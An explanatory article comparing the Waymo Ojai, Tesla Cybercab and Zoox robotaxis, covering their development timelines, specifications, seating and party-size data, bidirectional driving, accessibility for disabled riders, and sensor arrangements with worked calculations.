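# Waymo Ojai, Tesla Cybercab and Zoox: three purpose-built robotaxis compared

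## The three vehicles and how they reached the road

A robotaxi is a driverless taxi that passengers order through a phone app. Software steers, brakes and chooses the route. In 2026, three American companies carried passengers in vehicles designed almost solely for this work. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, introduced a van called the Ojai. Tesla introduced the two-seat Cybercab. Zoox, a subsidiary of Amazon, ran a boxy four-seat vehicle also called Zoox.

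All three companies began with ordinary cars. Waymo used Chrysler Pacifica minivans and then the Jaguar I-PACE, an electric crossover that it fitted with its own sensors and computers. Tesla opened its Robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with the Model Y, an SUV it sells to the public. Zoox tested its software on Toyota Highlanders. Converting an existing car is the quick way to start because the car already meets the safety rules and lets a human take over during testing.

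A consumer car is a less obvious choice for a large fleet, because its front is designed for a driver who is no longer there and the operator depends on another company keeping the model in production. George (2026), in *Waymo's New Zeekr Cab Has A Real Name*, reported in January that Waymo had about 1,000 more I-PACEs on order and would then move to the Ojai and the Hyundai Ioniq 5. Waymo's spokesman Chris Bonelli told George that the new equipment needs far fewer sensors, which makes the vehicle cheaper and simpler to produce. That saving is not a reason to build a dedicated body, since the Ioniq 5 is a consumer car and gets the same equipment.

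The better argument for purpose-built robotaxis is that removing the driver frees up space and reduces the number of parts. A designer can lower the floor, turn the seats around or leave out the steering column. Tesla said its priorities for the Cybercab were cheap production, easy manufacture and low energy use, and a small car with no controls helps with each. Waymo and Tesla both still use converted cars, however. Waymo is adding Ioniq 5s, and Tesla sends a Model Y when more than two people want to travel together.

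### How a robotaxi perceives the road

The three vehicles differ most in their sensors. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser light, and many thousands of these measurements make a three-dimensional map of the surroundings. Radar does something similar with radio waves. It produces a coarser picture, but it also measures how fast an object is approaching and works in darkness, rain and fog. A camera records colour and fine detail, which a vehicle needs for traffic lights and road signs, but its image is flat, so software has to infer distances.

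Waymo and Zoox use sensor fusion, which combines readings from different kinds of sensors into one picture of the surroundings. Tesla's Cybercab has no lidar or radar, and its software builds the whole picture from camera video.

Each robotaxi company carries passengers only within its service area, meaning the streets and conditions in which it allows rides. In November 2026, Zoox's service area in Las Vegas covered the Strip, downtown and the Arts District, plus trips to the airport.

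### Ojai, Cybercab and Zoox

Zeekr, a brand of the Chinese carmaker Geely, builds the Ojai's base vehicle in Ningbo, China, and Waymo installs the self-driving equipment at a factory in Mesa, Arizona. Geely's development centre in Gothenburg, Sweden, did most of the engineering, according to Newmobility.news' *Waymo unleashes its Swedish-Chinese Zeekr robotaxi in San Francisco* (2026). The Ojai is a minivan with sliding doors, a flat floor and a low step. Waymo's *Same Driver, new vehicle* also lists three large screens, braille markings and a handle built into the seat for riders who need support. The vehicle has cameras, lidar, radar and a steering wheel. It is the first to use the sixth generation of the Waymo Driver, Waymo's name for its self-driving system of sensors, computers and software. Waymo takes up to four riders, in any seat except the driver's. Riders in the front passenger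 seat may use the screen, but Waymo asks them not to touch the other controls.

Tesla designed the Cybercab itself and builds it at its factory near Austin. It is a low coupé with two seats side by side and two doors that swing upwards and open and close automatically. It has no steering wheel, pedals, side mirrors or rear window. The car runs a version of Full Self-Driving, the software Tesla also offers on its consumer cars. As Kothari noted in *Tesla Begins Cybercab Production. Now Comes The Hard Part*, private owners in February 2026 still had to supervise that software at all times, which a Cybercab passenger has no means of doing. InsideEVs reported the car's weight as 3,113 pounds, about 700 pounds less than the lightest Tesla Model 3 and less than any other electric car on the American market in June 2026.

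Zoox, founded in 2014 and owned by Amazon since 2020, designs and builds its vehicle in California. Four passengers sit in two facing pairs, with sliding doors on both sides of the cabin. The vehicle drives equally well in both directions, so it has no fixed front or back. It uses cameras, lidar and radar to sense the road. It has no steering wheel, pedals or driver's seat, which TechSpot's *Zoox is taking on Waymo in San Francisco with free rides* (2026) treats as the clearest difference from the Waymo cars that San Franciscans already knew.

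### Specifications

The companies have published little about these vehicles, although they already carry the public. The Cybercab is the best documented because Tesla had to file test results with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which oversees range and efficiency ratings in the United States.

| | Waymo Ojai | Tesla Cybercab | Zoox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Zeekr (base vehicle), Waymo (self-driving system) | Tesla | Zoox |
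| Places for riders | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Doors | Sliding | Two, upward-swinging, automatic | Sliding, on both sides |
| Sensors | Cameras, lidar, radar | Cameras | Cameras, lidar, radar |
| Steering wheel | Yes | No | No |
| Dimensions | Not published | Not published | 3.63 m long |
| Battery | 93 kWh | About 48 kWh | 133 kWh |
| Range | Not published | 418 miles in the laboratory, before adjustment | Not published in miles |
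| Top speed | Not published | Not published | 75 mph |

The Zoox figures are the company's own, from the unveiling in December 2020. Zoox gave the vehicle's endurance as up to 16 hours on one charge, rather than as a range in miles. Hours are a sensible unit for a taxi, but they don't allow a comparison with the other two vehicles.

In January 2026 George relayed reports that the Ojai had a 76 kWh battery, but certification documents at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, are better evidence and give 93 kWh. ArenaEV also reported 93 kWh when the first public rides were announced. The smaller figure matches the standard battery of the Zeekr Mix, a related van sold in China, so reporters may have carried it over. The only indication of the Ojai's speed comes from an early prototype on display at the Petersen Automotive Museum, which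 lists it at "65+ mph" in *2022 Zeekr CM1e Prototype*.

The Cybercab's 418-mile range comes from a laboratory test, and official ratings are normally well below such results. InsideEVs adjusted it to about 293 miles, 70% of the laboratory figure. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Cybercab Specs Are Public* (2026) gives a similar estimate of around 300 miles or less.

The battery's specifications support the lower range figure. The filing describes a 326-volt battery with a capacity of 146 ampere-hours, or 47.6 kWh. That would be 114 watt-hours per mile over 418 miles. Over 293 miles it is 162, very close to the 165 that CleanTechnica lists as the car's efficiency. *New Tesla Cybercab*, from Auto Express, gives a battery size of 53.3 kWh, which doesn't fit the voltage and capacity in the filing but may include energy lost in charging. Tesla hasn't published the car's dimensions, but Auto Express compares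 its size to a Volkswagen Golf's.

George points out that range matters less in ride-hailing than in a private car, because the trips are short. It matters more to the operator than to the passenger, since a vehicle earns nothing while it charges.

### From unveiling to first fares

- **14 December 2020:** Zoox unveils its carriage.
- **28 December 2021:** Waymo and Geely announce that they will develop a robotaxi together.
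- **10 October 2024:** Tesla unveils the Cybercab near Los Angeles.
- **10 September 2025:** Zoox opens free rides to the public in Las Vegas. San Francisco follows on 18 November, with a waiting list.
- **17 February 2026:** Tesla announces the first Cybercab off its Texas production line. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, declares the start of production on 24 April, as Claims Journal (2026) reported.
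- **28 May 2026:** Waymo announces the first public riders for the Ojai, a selected group in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Deploy Robotaxi Built With Zeekr to Expand Public Rides* (2026). Their free rides start in June.
- **10 August 2026:** Zoox carries its first paying passengers, in Las Vegas. Reuters' *Amazon’s Zoox to start paid robotaxi rides in Vegas next week* (2026) had given the plan five days earlier, shortly after NHTSA granted the necessary exemption.
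- **14 to 19 August 2026:** California approves paid rides in the Ojai, and Waymo opens the van to all its riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles, as Washenko (2026) reported in *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*.
- **3 to 4 September 2026:** Tesla begins public Cybercab rides in Austin, the launch that Moon (2026) covered in *Tesla starts offering Cybercab robotaxi rides*.

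All three vehicles started earning fares within about four weeks of one another. Zoox took five years and eight months to get from unveiling to first fare, and Tesla took just under two years. These times are not directly comparable, because Tesla showed the Cybercab late in its development and could add it to a service already running with Model Ys, whereas Zoox had to build a vehicle and a taxi business at the same time.

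Zoox was the first company in the US to charge for rides in a vehicle without human controls (Claims Journal, *Amazon's Zoox to Levy Fares, in US First for Controls-Free Taxis*, 2026), but Waymo had already been charging for driverless rides in converted cars for years. Zoox's rides in San Francisco were still free in September 2026 because the company lacked the state permits to charge.

### What counts as purpose-built

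A purpose-built robotaxi is a vehicle designed mainly to carry passengers without a driver, rather than a consumer car fitted with self-driving equipment. Zoox's vehicle and the Cybercab clearly meet this definition. The Ojai is harder to classify because press accounts of it conflict. Quartz (2026) called it Waymo's first vehicle "designed from the ground up as a robotaxi". InsideEVs, in *Waymo Says Its Next-Gen Ojai Robotaxis Are Ready For Prime Time*, called it a heavily modified version of an electric vehicle that Zeekr had developed. Some reports describe it as a customised Zeekr Mix.

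The last description is probably wrong, or at least reverses the order of events. Waymo and Geely announced their project in December 2021, and a prototype was being tested in Sweden by March 2022. Zeekr did not show the Mix until April 2024. The two vehicles also have different model codes, CM1e for the Ojai's base vehicle and CM2E for the Mix. Newmobility.news reports that Zeekr has no other known American customer for the CM1e, and George describes the van as made exclusively for Waymo. Given these dates, the Mix looks more like a related consumer model than the vehicle the robotaxi was based on, although only Geely knows how much work the two projects shared.

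The Ojai and the Mix both use SEA-M, a version of the electric platform that Geely uses across its brands. A platform is the floor, suspension, battery mounting and motors that several models share. Both vehicles also have sliding doors and no pillar between the front and rear openings. The museum's prototype has the same 310 kW motor output as the Mix, although the Ojai in service has only 200 kW. "From the ground up" is therefore too strong, because Waymo did not commission the platform from scratch.

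Beyond that base, the vehicle is Waymo's own, including the cabin fittings for riders and the sensor mountings with their heaters and small wipers. According to Newmobility.news, Waymo engineered its sixth-generation hardware around this vehicle, which would make abandoning it costly.

Sharing a platform should not disqualify the Ojai as a purpose-built robotaxi. In 2022, Tesla executives persuaded Musk to plan the Cybercab and a cheap consumer car on one platform and one assembly line. If Tesla had gone on to sell the consumer car, people wouldn't call the Cybercab a converted car.

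The steering wheel is a more serious objection to calling the Ojai purpose-built. Newmobility.news writes that Waymo had no need to arrange the cabin around a conventional driver, but the van in service still has a driver's seat, which riders can't use. The museum counts five seats in the prototype, and Waymo's riders can use four, the same number as in its other vehicles. The prototype's steering wheel and side mirrors are removable, so the designers evidently also had use without them in mind. The Ojai is therefore purpose-built in its cabin, equipment and intended customer, but it shares its base with family vans and has a driver's seat that Waymo has so far chosen to keep.

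## Seats, doors and direction of travel

Without a driver, a robotaxi's cabin mainly has to suit party size, the number of passengers travelling together on one booking. Waymo and Zoox built for up to four, and Tesla built for two. A spare seat adds weight and material to every trip, but with too few seats the company has to send a second vehicle or lose the customer. Which is more expensive depends on how often people travel in threes and fours. Robotaxi companies' reports to California's regulator now give a fair idea of how often they do.

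### Three cabins

The Ojai has the most familiar layout, with room for one rider beside the empty driver's seat and three behind. Waymo compares its sliding doors to a lift's. The doors, flat floor and low step let a rider step into the van instead of dropping down into a seat. The three screens adjust their content to where people sit. In an example from Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience*, a lone rider in the right rear seat gets full controls on one screen, while the other two show only the trip status or a background display.

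Tesla's Cybercab has two seats and no back row. Huxiu's *特斯拉无人出租车，为什么偏偏长这样？* (2026) gives its height as 1,408 mm, about the same as a Honda Civic's, and its width, which Tesla has published, as 1,754 mm. The length of about 4,445 mm is a press estimate from the car's proportions. The 572-litre boot behind the seats is larger than a long-wheelbase Mercedes E-Class's, so the car is well suited to two people with suitcases, although Engadget's *Ojai is Waymo's new driverless vehicle* remarked that it looks as if it would "struggle to hold two people and their groceries".

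The Cybercab's seat cushion sits barely above the door sill, so passengers have to bend their knees and sink into it, which Huxiu thinks will be awkward for some older or pregnant riders. The doors need motors because there is no driver to shut one that a passenger leaves open. They swing upwards, which gives people more headroom as they duck under the low roof. Huxiu suggests that sliding doors, which Waymo and Zoox both chose, might still be more practical for a taxi that stops at kerbs all day.

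Zoox's facing rows, which Hall (2026) calls "carriage-style seating" in *Zoox Robotaxi Launches in Santa Monica*, leave no space for a conventional boot, so bags go in the cabin with the passengers. However, the Zoox vehicle is about 80 cm shorter than the Cybercab's estimated length and seats twice as many people. Tesla uses the extra length for a sloping nose and a large boot. Compared with Zoox's layout, the Cybercab's two-seat layout saves weight and energy but not road space.

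### The 90% claim

Tesla's main argument for two seats is that most miles are driven with only one or two people in the car. On the company's earnings call for the fourth quarter of 2025, Musk put the share at "90% of miles driven", crediting the point to Lars Moravy, Tesla's head of vehicle engineering, who had just made it. The remarks quoted by Teslarati don't include the dataset behind the figure. The Cybercab's lead engineer has given the same reason, according to a paraphrase in Teslarati's *Tesla lead engineer*.

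Musk's statistic could not be traced any further. His terms, "miles driven" and "occupants", are typical of statistics on general traffic, which is mostly private cars. The
statistic most likely came from a household travel survey, though this is a guess.

Electrek and Huxiu both changed the claim from a share of miles to a share of trips. After the Cybercab's unveiling in October 2024, Electrek wrote, without giving a source, that 90% of rideshare rides are for two passengers or fewer. The two shares can differ. If nine people each ride alone for one mile and a family of four rides for nine miles, 90% of the trips carry one or two people, but those trips cover only half of the miles.

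Occupants of private cars and taxis also need to be counted separately. Two people in a private car would need two seats in a robotaxi, because the driver is making the journey too. In a human-driven taxi, two occupants are a driver and one passenger, so a robotaxi would need only one seat for the same trip. Private-car figures also include drivers who are only taking somebody else somewhere, such as a parent on the school run.

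### What robotaxi riders do

From July to September 2025, 71% of Waymo's trips in California carried one passenger, 15% carried two, 6% carried three and 3% carried four, according to Teslarati's *Waymo rider data hints that Tesla’s Cybercab strategy might be the smartest*. The other 5% carried nobody. Karim Dia Toubajie, a designer at Toyota Connected Europe, calculated these shares from Waymo's filings with the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides and requires driverless car companies to report the number of passengers on each trip.

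It is unclear why some trips were empty. Tesla North's *Tesla’s Two-Seat Cybercab Design Justified by New Waymo Data* (2025) guesses that they were deliveries or vehicles repositioning themselves, but Teslarati says that the data exclude operational trips such as depot runs. Either way, the empty trips shouldn't count as evidence for small cars. Without them, 90.5% of trips carried one or two people and 9.5% carried three or four.

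These shares are second-hand, but they can be checked against the monthly totals. Platform Aeronaut, a website that tabulates the CPUC filings, lists 2.68 million Waymo trips and 3.76 million passengers for the same three months, or 1.40 passengers per trip. Toubajie's shares give an average of 1.38 excluding empty trips and 1.31 including them, so the version that excludes them is closer to the CPUC figure. Abdelhalim (2026), in *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*, also found an average of about 1.4 across 13.8 million trips between August 2023 and December 2025.

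The claim can also be tested in miles, because the same tables include passenger miles, which count each person's journey separately. Our World in Data's *Total monthly distance traveled by passengers in California's driverless taxis* (2026) gives the example of a five-kilometre trip by two people, which makes ten passenger-kilometres. Dividing Waymo's passenger miles by its miles with passengers aboard gives an average of 1.34 people per mile for July to September 2025, slightly below the 1.40 per trip. Larger parties therefore took somewhat shorter rides on average, and the share of miles with one or two people was probably a little above 90%.

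Tesla's figure holds for Waymo's riders, whether one counts trips or miles. Tesla can't have based the design on these filings, because it unveiled the two-seater almost nine months before the quarter began. The filings also undercount larger groups, since a group of five can't fit into a Waymo and either travels another way or splits up and appears as two smaller parties.

The 2026 figures give weaker support to Tesla's two-seat design. Waymo's average jumped from 1.26 passengers per trip in March to 1.56 in April and had reached 1.59 by June, although the number of trips hardly changed between March and April. Riders don't usually change their habits that quickly, so a change in counting or in the redacted parts of the filings is a more likely cause. It isn't clear which level is right. At an average of 1.59, up to 29% of trips could have carried three or four people, if every trip had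 at least one passenger.

Zoox's riders seldom fill its four seats. Platform Aeronaut's figures for January to June 2026 show 60,404 trips in California with an average of 1.20 passengers, so at most one trip in ten carried three or four people. Those rides were free and partly limited to people from a waiting list, so paying customers may behave differently. CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting* notes that Zoox had to correct errors in its passenger counts for parts of 2025. Tesla filed no reports for these programmes up to June 2026.

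### A thousand bookings

The table applies Waymo's 2025 shares to 1,000 bookings. The last column instead uses shares invented for illustration, with more couples and groups, which give an average of 1.56, the level Waymo reported for April 2026.

| | Waymo's shares, July to September 2025 | Illustrative shares |
|---|---|---|
| Bookings for one rider | 747 | 600 |
| Bookings for two | 158 | 280 |
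| Bookings for three | 63 | 80 |
| Bookings for four | 32 | 40 |
| Average party size | 1.38 | 1.56 |
| Bookings that fit in one two-seater | 905 | 880 |
| Vehicle trips with two-seaters only | 1,095 | 1,120 |
| Vehicle trips with four-seaters only | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Every party of three or four needs two Cybercabs, so the 95 larger parties in the Waymo column add only 95 vehicle trips. A fleet of two-seaters would still be cheaper if each vehicle trip cost at least 9% less than in a four-seater, or 11% less with the illustrative shares. Passengers would also fill 63% of the seats in the two-seaters in the Waymo column, compared with about 35% in the four-seaters.

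The calculation assumes that groups will split up, but some can't. Waymo's rules in California require an adult account holder to accompany anyone under 18. Under a rule like that, a parent with two small children couldn't split the family between two-seaters. Friends on the way to dinner could split up but may prefer a competitor with a bigger car. Some of the 95 extra vehicle trips would therefore be lost bookings.

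### Mixed fleets and busy hours

Tesla avoids most of this problem by sending a Model Y to larger groups. If its group sizes matched Waymo's, a mixed fleet would need only 1,000 vehicle trips, 905 of them by Cybercabs. Musk expects Tesla to eventually build far more Cybercabs than all its other vehicles combined, which is consistent with those proportions.

A mixed fleet drives farther to pickups, because a party of three can't take the nearest car if it has only two seats. Suppose one vehicle in ten is large and the free vehicles are scattered at random. The typical distance to the nearest suitable vehicle grows with the square root of the area per suitable vehicle, so a large party's car comes from about 3.2 times (√10) as far away as it would if every vehicle had four seats. For small parties the distance grows by only 5%. Across all bookings, the miles driven to pickups rise by about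 a quarter.

Trips to pickups made up only 15% of Waymo's mileage in California in June 2026, so the increase would be about 4% of all miles. Splitting every large party between two Cybercabs would add nearly 10%. The mixed fleet is therefore better on an average day, though families and groups would wait longer for their cars.

Average party size is a poor guide to the groups a robotaxi will pick up at an airport on a Friday evening. Families land together with their luggage, and late at night groups leave bars and concerts at the same time. Large parties probably cluster at these places and times, but Waymo redacts parts of its reports, and the published shares don't break party size down by time or place.

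In another hypothetical case, an airport gets 100 bookings within a few minutes, 30 of them for three or four people. The operator has 90 two-seaters and ten larger vehicles nearby, which matches average demand. The larger vehicles take ten of the groups. The other 20 groups need 40 two-seaters and the small parties need 70, so the operator is 20 vehicles short. A fleet of 100 four-seaters would have carried everyone. Tesla could send more Model Ys to the airport in advance, since flight times are predictable, but that would leave fewer for other areas.

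Fortune (2024) reported that Tesla's Robovan, which Musk unveiled alongside the Cybercab, would seat up to 20 people, but Tesla gave neither a price nor a production date. Larger groups also have to split up in Waymo's and Zoox's vehicles, since a party of five needs two of them.

### Driving in both directions

Ordinary cars with front-wheel steering reverse slowly, even if they have sensors all round and an electric motor that can run backwards. In reverse, the steered wheels are at the back, so a small correction swings the body around and the car becomes hard to keep straight at speed. A car's headlights and longest-range sensors also usually point forwards.

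Zoox made both ends of its vehicle alike and put steering on both axles, so it can drive in either direction. To change direction, the vehicle stops, and the software then treats the other end as the front and rotates its map of the surroundings by 180 degrees. The vehicle shows white lights at the new front and red lights at the new rear, and its indicators change sides. It can then accelerate to normal speed in the new direction.

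Steering on both axles is useful even when the vehicle doesn't need to reverse its direction of travel. If only the front wheels steer, the turning radius is roughly *L* / tan *δ*, where *L* is the distance between the axles and *δ* is the angle of the wheels. If the rear wheels turn by the same angle in the opposite direction, the vehicle pivots around a point level with its middle and the radius halves to *L* / (2 tan *δ*). For example, with axles 2.5 m apart and wheels at 30 degrees, the radius shrinks from 4.3 m to 2.2 m. Turning all four wheels the same way instead moves the vehicle diagonally, which can help it out of a tight space at the kerb.

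Zoox's bidirectional design helps most on a dead-end street, where an ordinary car has to make a three-point turn. Zoox's vehicle drives in, lets its passengers out and leaves with the other end in front. It still has to change lanes, because American traffic keeps to the right, but it can do this by driving at a shallow diagonal. It can also leave a parking bay or a hotel driveway without backing out.

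Turning round is awkward for robotaxis. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), which contains the company's passenger safety plan, lists multi-point turns among the manoeuvres for which remote staff may help a vehicle. On most streets, though, Zoox's bidirectional design makes little difference. A vehicle at the kerb still has to wait for a gap in the traffic and cross to the other side before it can go back the way it came, and on a one-way street it can't go back at all.

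There are no published measurements of the time or mileage Zoox saves by skipping turns, and the CPUC figures are too coarse to reveal it. In June 2026, Zoox vehicles in California drove an average of 1.57 miles to each pickup, compared with 1.03 for Waymo vehicles. Zoox has a far smaller fleet, so its nearest free vehicle tends to be further away, which would hide any saving.

The second advantage is in manufacturing and repair. If a body looks the same when rotated 180 degrees, its front left corner is identical to its rear right corner, and a door from one side fits the other. Zoox can in principle stock about half as many different body panels. Matching drive hardware at both ends could also let one end move the vehicle if the other fails, provided the designers kept the two sets independent.

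A bidirectional vehicle needs two sets of some equipment that an ordinary car needs only once. It has steering gear on both axles, headlights at both ends, and sensors with equal range in both directions. It also needs doors on both sides, because the side next to the kerb changes when the vehicle changes direction. Its shape is a compromise, because a vehicle with matching ends can't combine a low nose with a tapering tail, as the Cybercab does to reduce air resistance.

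Half of the seats in the Zoox always face backwards, and some people feel sick when they can't see the turns coming. Groups of one or two can avoid this by taking the forward-facing row, and they would make up about nine in ten bookings if Zoox's party sizes matched Waymo's 2025 shares. But if the vehicle changes direction, that row then faces backwards. Facing seats also raise questions about crash protection, which belong with the discussion of federal safety rules.

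### Access for disabled riders and families

Companies may call a vehicle "accessible" without making clear whether it has a place for a wheelchair or only a low step. The Ojai's low step, flat floor and seat-mounted handle help people who can walk but find climbing difficult. They may also help someone who can move from a wheelchair to a seat and fold the chair. A person who stays in the wheelchair needs a ramp or lift, enough headroom and floor space, and restraints that hold the chair in place. Many powered chairs don't fold, so their users must stay in them during the journey.

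According to Waymo's advice letter, these riders can use its app in some areas to order a wheelchair-accessible van, driven by a human and supplied by a partner company, instead of an Ojai. People with other mobility needs can order the vans too. This is better than turning riders away, but it is an ordinary taxi service booked through Waymo's app. Whether it works depends on how many vans there are. The CPUC requires companies to report how many wheelchair rides people requested, how many went ahead, and how many failed because no van was available or the operator refused.

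The Cybercab looks like the hardest of the three to adapt for wheelchair users. Its two seats fill the width of a low cabin, and even someone transferring from a wheelchair would have to get down into the seat and back up. Zoox's open floor between the rows is closer to what a wheelchair user needs, but they would also need a ramp and restraints.

Blind riders first have to find the car, which may be waiting silently in a row of parked ones, with no driver to call out their name or get out and help. Waymo's app lets riders sound the horn or a chime, and it gives walking directions with vibrations and a compass that points to the vehicle. It also works with the screen readers built into phones. Support staff can look through the car's cameras to guide someone to it, and riders can turn on extra spoken information during the trip, such as why the car is giving way. These aids are part of Waymo's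 service and don't depend on the vehicle. The Ojai adds braille markings, and its flat floor should suit a guide dog.

*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (Huneycutt, 2026), the CPUC decision that approved the Ojai for paid rides, lists the National Federation of the Blind of California, the LightHouse for the Blind and Visually Impaired and the Foundation Fighting Blindness among 29 supporters of Waymo's request. The request also covered new parts of California, so their letters don't specifically endorse the van's cabin. Waymo works with the LightHouse and the National Federation of the Blind on its services, so these two groups are well informed but not entirely independent.

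Wheelchair users' groups are less visible in that decision. Waymo says it works with United Spinal Bay Area and the Northern California Spinal Cord Injury Foundation, but neither appears among the supporters, which doesn't mean they were opposed. The only objection relevant to disabled passengers came from San Diego's public transport agency, which feared that stalled Waymos could block its buses, trolleys and paratransit, the door-to-door service for people who can't use ordinary transit. The CPUC's staff dismissed the protest because it raised matters outside the scope of their review.

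The Ojai can take one parent with three children or two parents with two, and Waymo gives an accompanying adult extra time to install a child seat. Zoox's vehicle also has enough seats for either group. The Cybercab's boot can easily hold a pram, but the car seats only two, so one adult can travel with one child, while a couple with a baby need a Model Y.

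## How each vehicle senses the road

Tesla and Waymo have disagreed for years about whether a driverless car needs sensors other than cameras. Waymo's Ojai has a total of 23 cameras, lidars and radars for sensing the road, while Tesla's Cybercab relies on eight cameras. Zoox uses the same kinds of sensor as Waymo but arranges them differently.

### The Ojai's 23 sensors

Waymo (2024) listed 13 cameras, four lidars, six radars and a set of external microphones when it introduced the sixth-generation Waymo Driver. The cameras use a 17-megapixel image sensor, and Waymo says it would have needed more cameras with five- or eight-megapixel sensors. At the same level of detail, a 17-megapixel camera covers about twice the area of an eight-megapixel camera and more than three times the area of a five-megapixel one.

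Short-range lidars measure the distance to things close to the van, such as a cyclist or an opening car door, and the software matches those distances to the camera images. Microphones around the roof dome pick up sirens and railway crossings with less wind noise. Waymo says they can often detect which way a siren is moving before the emergency vehicle is in view.

The radars are imaging radars, which have finer resolution than the radar in ordinary cars. A radar's resolution depends on the width of its beam, which is at best roughly the wavelength divided by the antenna's width. Car radars work at about 77 GHz, a wavelength of 3.9 mm, so a 10 cm antenna gives a beam of about 2.2 degrees. At 50 m that beam is almost 2 m wide, and the echo from a pedestrian can merge with the echo from a parked van beside them. Imaging radars combine many small antennas to imitate a wider one. Waymo designed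 its version, which first appeared on the Jaguar, to detect stationary and barely moving objects as well as moving traffic (Waymo, 2020).

Waymo says its sixth-generation sensors have a range of up to 500 m but doesn't say which ones. In 2020 it said its long-range cameras had a range of more than 500 m and its lidar more than 300 m, so the 500 m figure probably describes the cameras.

Robotaxis spend long hours outdoors with nobody to wipe the lenses. The Ojai uses heaters and wipers to keep them clear, and Waymo can change the cleaning equipment for colder cities. If a camera's view is still poor, the van can use its lidar and radar.

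The Jaguar I-PACE had 29 cameras, five lidars and six radars, according to Li in *Waymo’s 6th-generation hardware has a ‘significantly reduced cost’*. The Ojai has 23 sensors in total, 42.5% fewer than the Jaguar's 40. The number of radars stayed at six. Electrek's *Waymo starts offering rides in new Ojai robotaxi with 6th-gen Driver* reported that it had fallen, but this is inconsistent with the 42% cut in sensors reported in the same article. The cut would have been 44% if the Jaguar had had seven radars, and 45% if it had had eight.

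Sixteen of the 17 sensors that Waymo removed were cameras. Waymo also switched to sharper cameras and moved work from separate hardware onto chips it designed. Semafor's *Waymo builds custom chip for robotaxi fleet* (2026) describes one that processes raw camera, lidar and radar data within milliseconds. The van may collect as much information as the Jaguar did. If all 13 cameras have the 17-megapixel sensor, together they record 221 million pixels at a time, about as many as 28 eight-megapixel cameras.

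### The Cybercab's eight cameras

*Tesla Cybercab Roundup* (Alvarez, 2026) lists eight cameras on the Cybercab: two at the windscreen, one on the front bumper, one on each front fender, one in each door pillar and one at the rear. Notebookcheck also counts eight, plus one in the cabin. The Cybercab has no side mirrors. On Tesla's other cars, the fender cameras face backwards and cover much of what a driver would check in the mirrors.

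The car's one radar is above the passengers' heads and plays no part in driving. It estimates their size and weight so that the airbags can adjust. The car also has microphones on the outside. Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* (2026) mentions them in connection with the two-way link that lets emergency crews talk to Tesla's staff, but doesn't say whether the car also uses them to detect sirens. Alvarez describes the onboard computer as similar to Hardware 4, the computer in Tesla's recent consumer cars, with changes that Tesla hasn't disclosed.

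A dirty lens is a bigger problem for the Cybercab than for the Ojai, because the Cybercab has no lidar or radar to fall back on. Tesla North's *Tesla Cybercab Camera Washers Caught in Action at Giga Texas* (2026) describes footage from the Texas factory on 10 March 2026 that showed jets of fluid cleaning the fender, door-pillar and rear cameras. Carscoops reported that Tesla had also put camera washers on Model Ys in its Robotaxi service. Passengers can't turn the Cybercab's ventilation off completely. Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026) explains that air may keep flowing to maintain the car's visibility, presumably by stopping the windscreen from misting up in front of the cameras.

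The emergency guide also shows a canister of compressed air between the rear wheels, with hoses running throughout the car. Tesla doesn't say what the air is for, but blowing water off lenses would be a natural use.

### Zoox's four corners

Zoox puts its sensors in pods at the four corners of the vehicle, as its *Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025) shows. According to Amazon, each corner has a 270-degree field of view. Corners suit sensors because the vehicle's body blocks only a quarter of the circle. The four blocked quarters point in different directions, so three of the four pods can cover any distant object, and at least two still can if one pod fails. Fewer pods cover the area close to the vehicle. For example, only the two pods on the same side cover someone standing beside the middle of a door.

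Zoox's corner pods also help at junctions because they are at the end of the vehicle, whereas a human driver sits well behind the front bumper and has to edge forward to see past a parked van. The pods cover both directions of travel equally well, which suits a bidirectional vehicle.

Zoox's *The robotaxi designed around you* (2025) lists cameras, radars and lidars, but not their numbers, and claims a range of more than 150 m in all directions. That is much shorter than Waymo's 500 m but enough for city streets. Even at its top speed of 75 mph, the vehicle would need about 130 m to stop, assuming a half-second delay and firm braking at 5 m/s². On a slippery road where it could brake at only 3 m/s², it would need just over 200 m, which is beyond the range Zoox claims. At 40 mph on the same road, it would need only about 60 m.

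Zoox's pods also have long-wave infrared cameras, according to a summary of a Zoox talk published by Scale AI, a supplier of AI training data. Neither of the other vehicles is known to have these thermal cameras, which detect the heat that objects give off, so a person stands out on an unlit street even without headlights. The contrast is weakest when the surroundings are as warm as skin, which happens often in a Las Vegas summer. Zoox's 2025 brochure doesn't mention thermal cameras or microphones, although the doors have a two-way audio link to Zoox's staff.

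| | Waymo Ojai | Tesla Cybercab | Zoox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside cameras | 13 | 8 | Yes, number not given |
| Lidars | 4 | None | Yes, number not given |
| Radars for driving | 6 | None | Yes, number not given |
| Thermal cameras | None listed | None listed | Described in a company talk |
| Outside microphones | Yes, used to detect sirens | Yes, used for talking to staff | Two-way audio at the doors |
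| Range claimed | Up to 500 m | Not given | Over 150 m |
| Lens cleaning | Heaters and wipers | Fluid jets | Not described |

### Measuring distance

A lidar pulse takes a third of a microsecond to reach an object 50 m away and return. If the timing is off by a tenth of a nanosecond, the measured distance is off by 1.5 cm, and this error hardly grows with distance. Waymo (2026) claims "millimeter precision" for its lidar, while its description of the Ojai's sensors gives centimetre-scale accuracy. The difference doesn't matter much here, because distances estimated from cameras can be wrong by metres.

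The simplest way to get distance from cameras is to use two of them, side by side. A nearby object appears in noticeably different places in the two images, and a distant one in almost the same place. If the cameras are a distance *B* apart and have a focal length of *f*, measured in pixels, an object at distance *z* shifts between the images by

*d* = *f* × *B* / *z*.

The software measures *d* and works out *z*. When *z* is large, *d* is small, so a tiny mistake in matching the images makes a big difference:

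error in *z* ≈ *z*² × (error in *d*) / (*f* × *B*).

The error grows with the square of the distance. The table uses a focal length of 2,000 pixels, cameras 0.2 m apart and a matching error of a quarter of a pixel.

| Distance | Shift between the images | Error in distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 40 pixels | 0.06 m |
| 25 m | 16 pixels | 0.4 m |
| 50 m | 8 pixels | 1.6 m |
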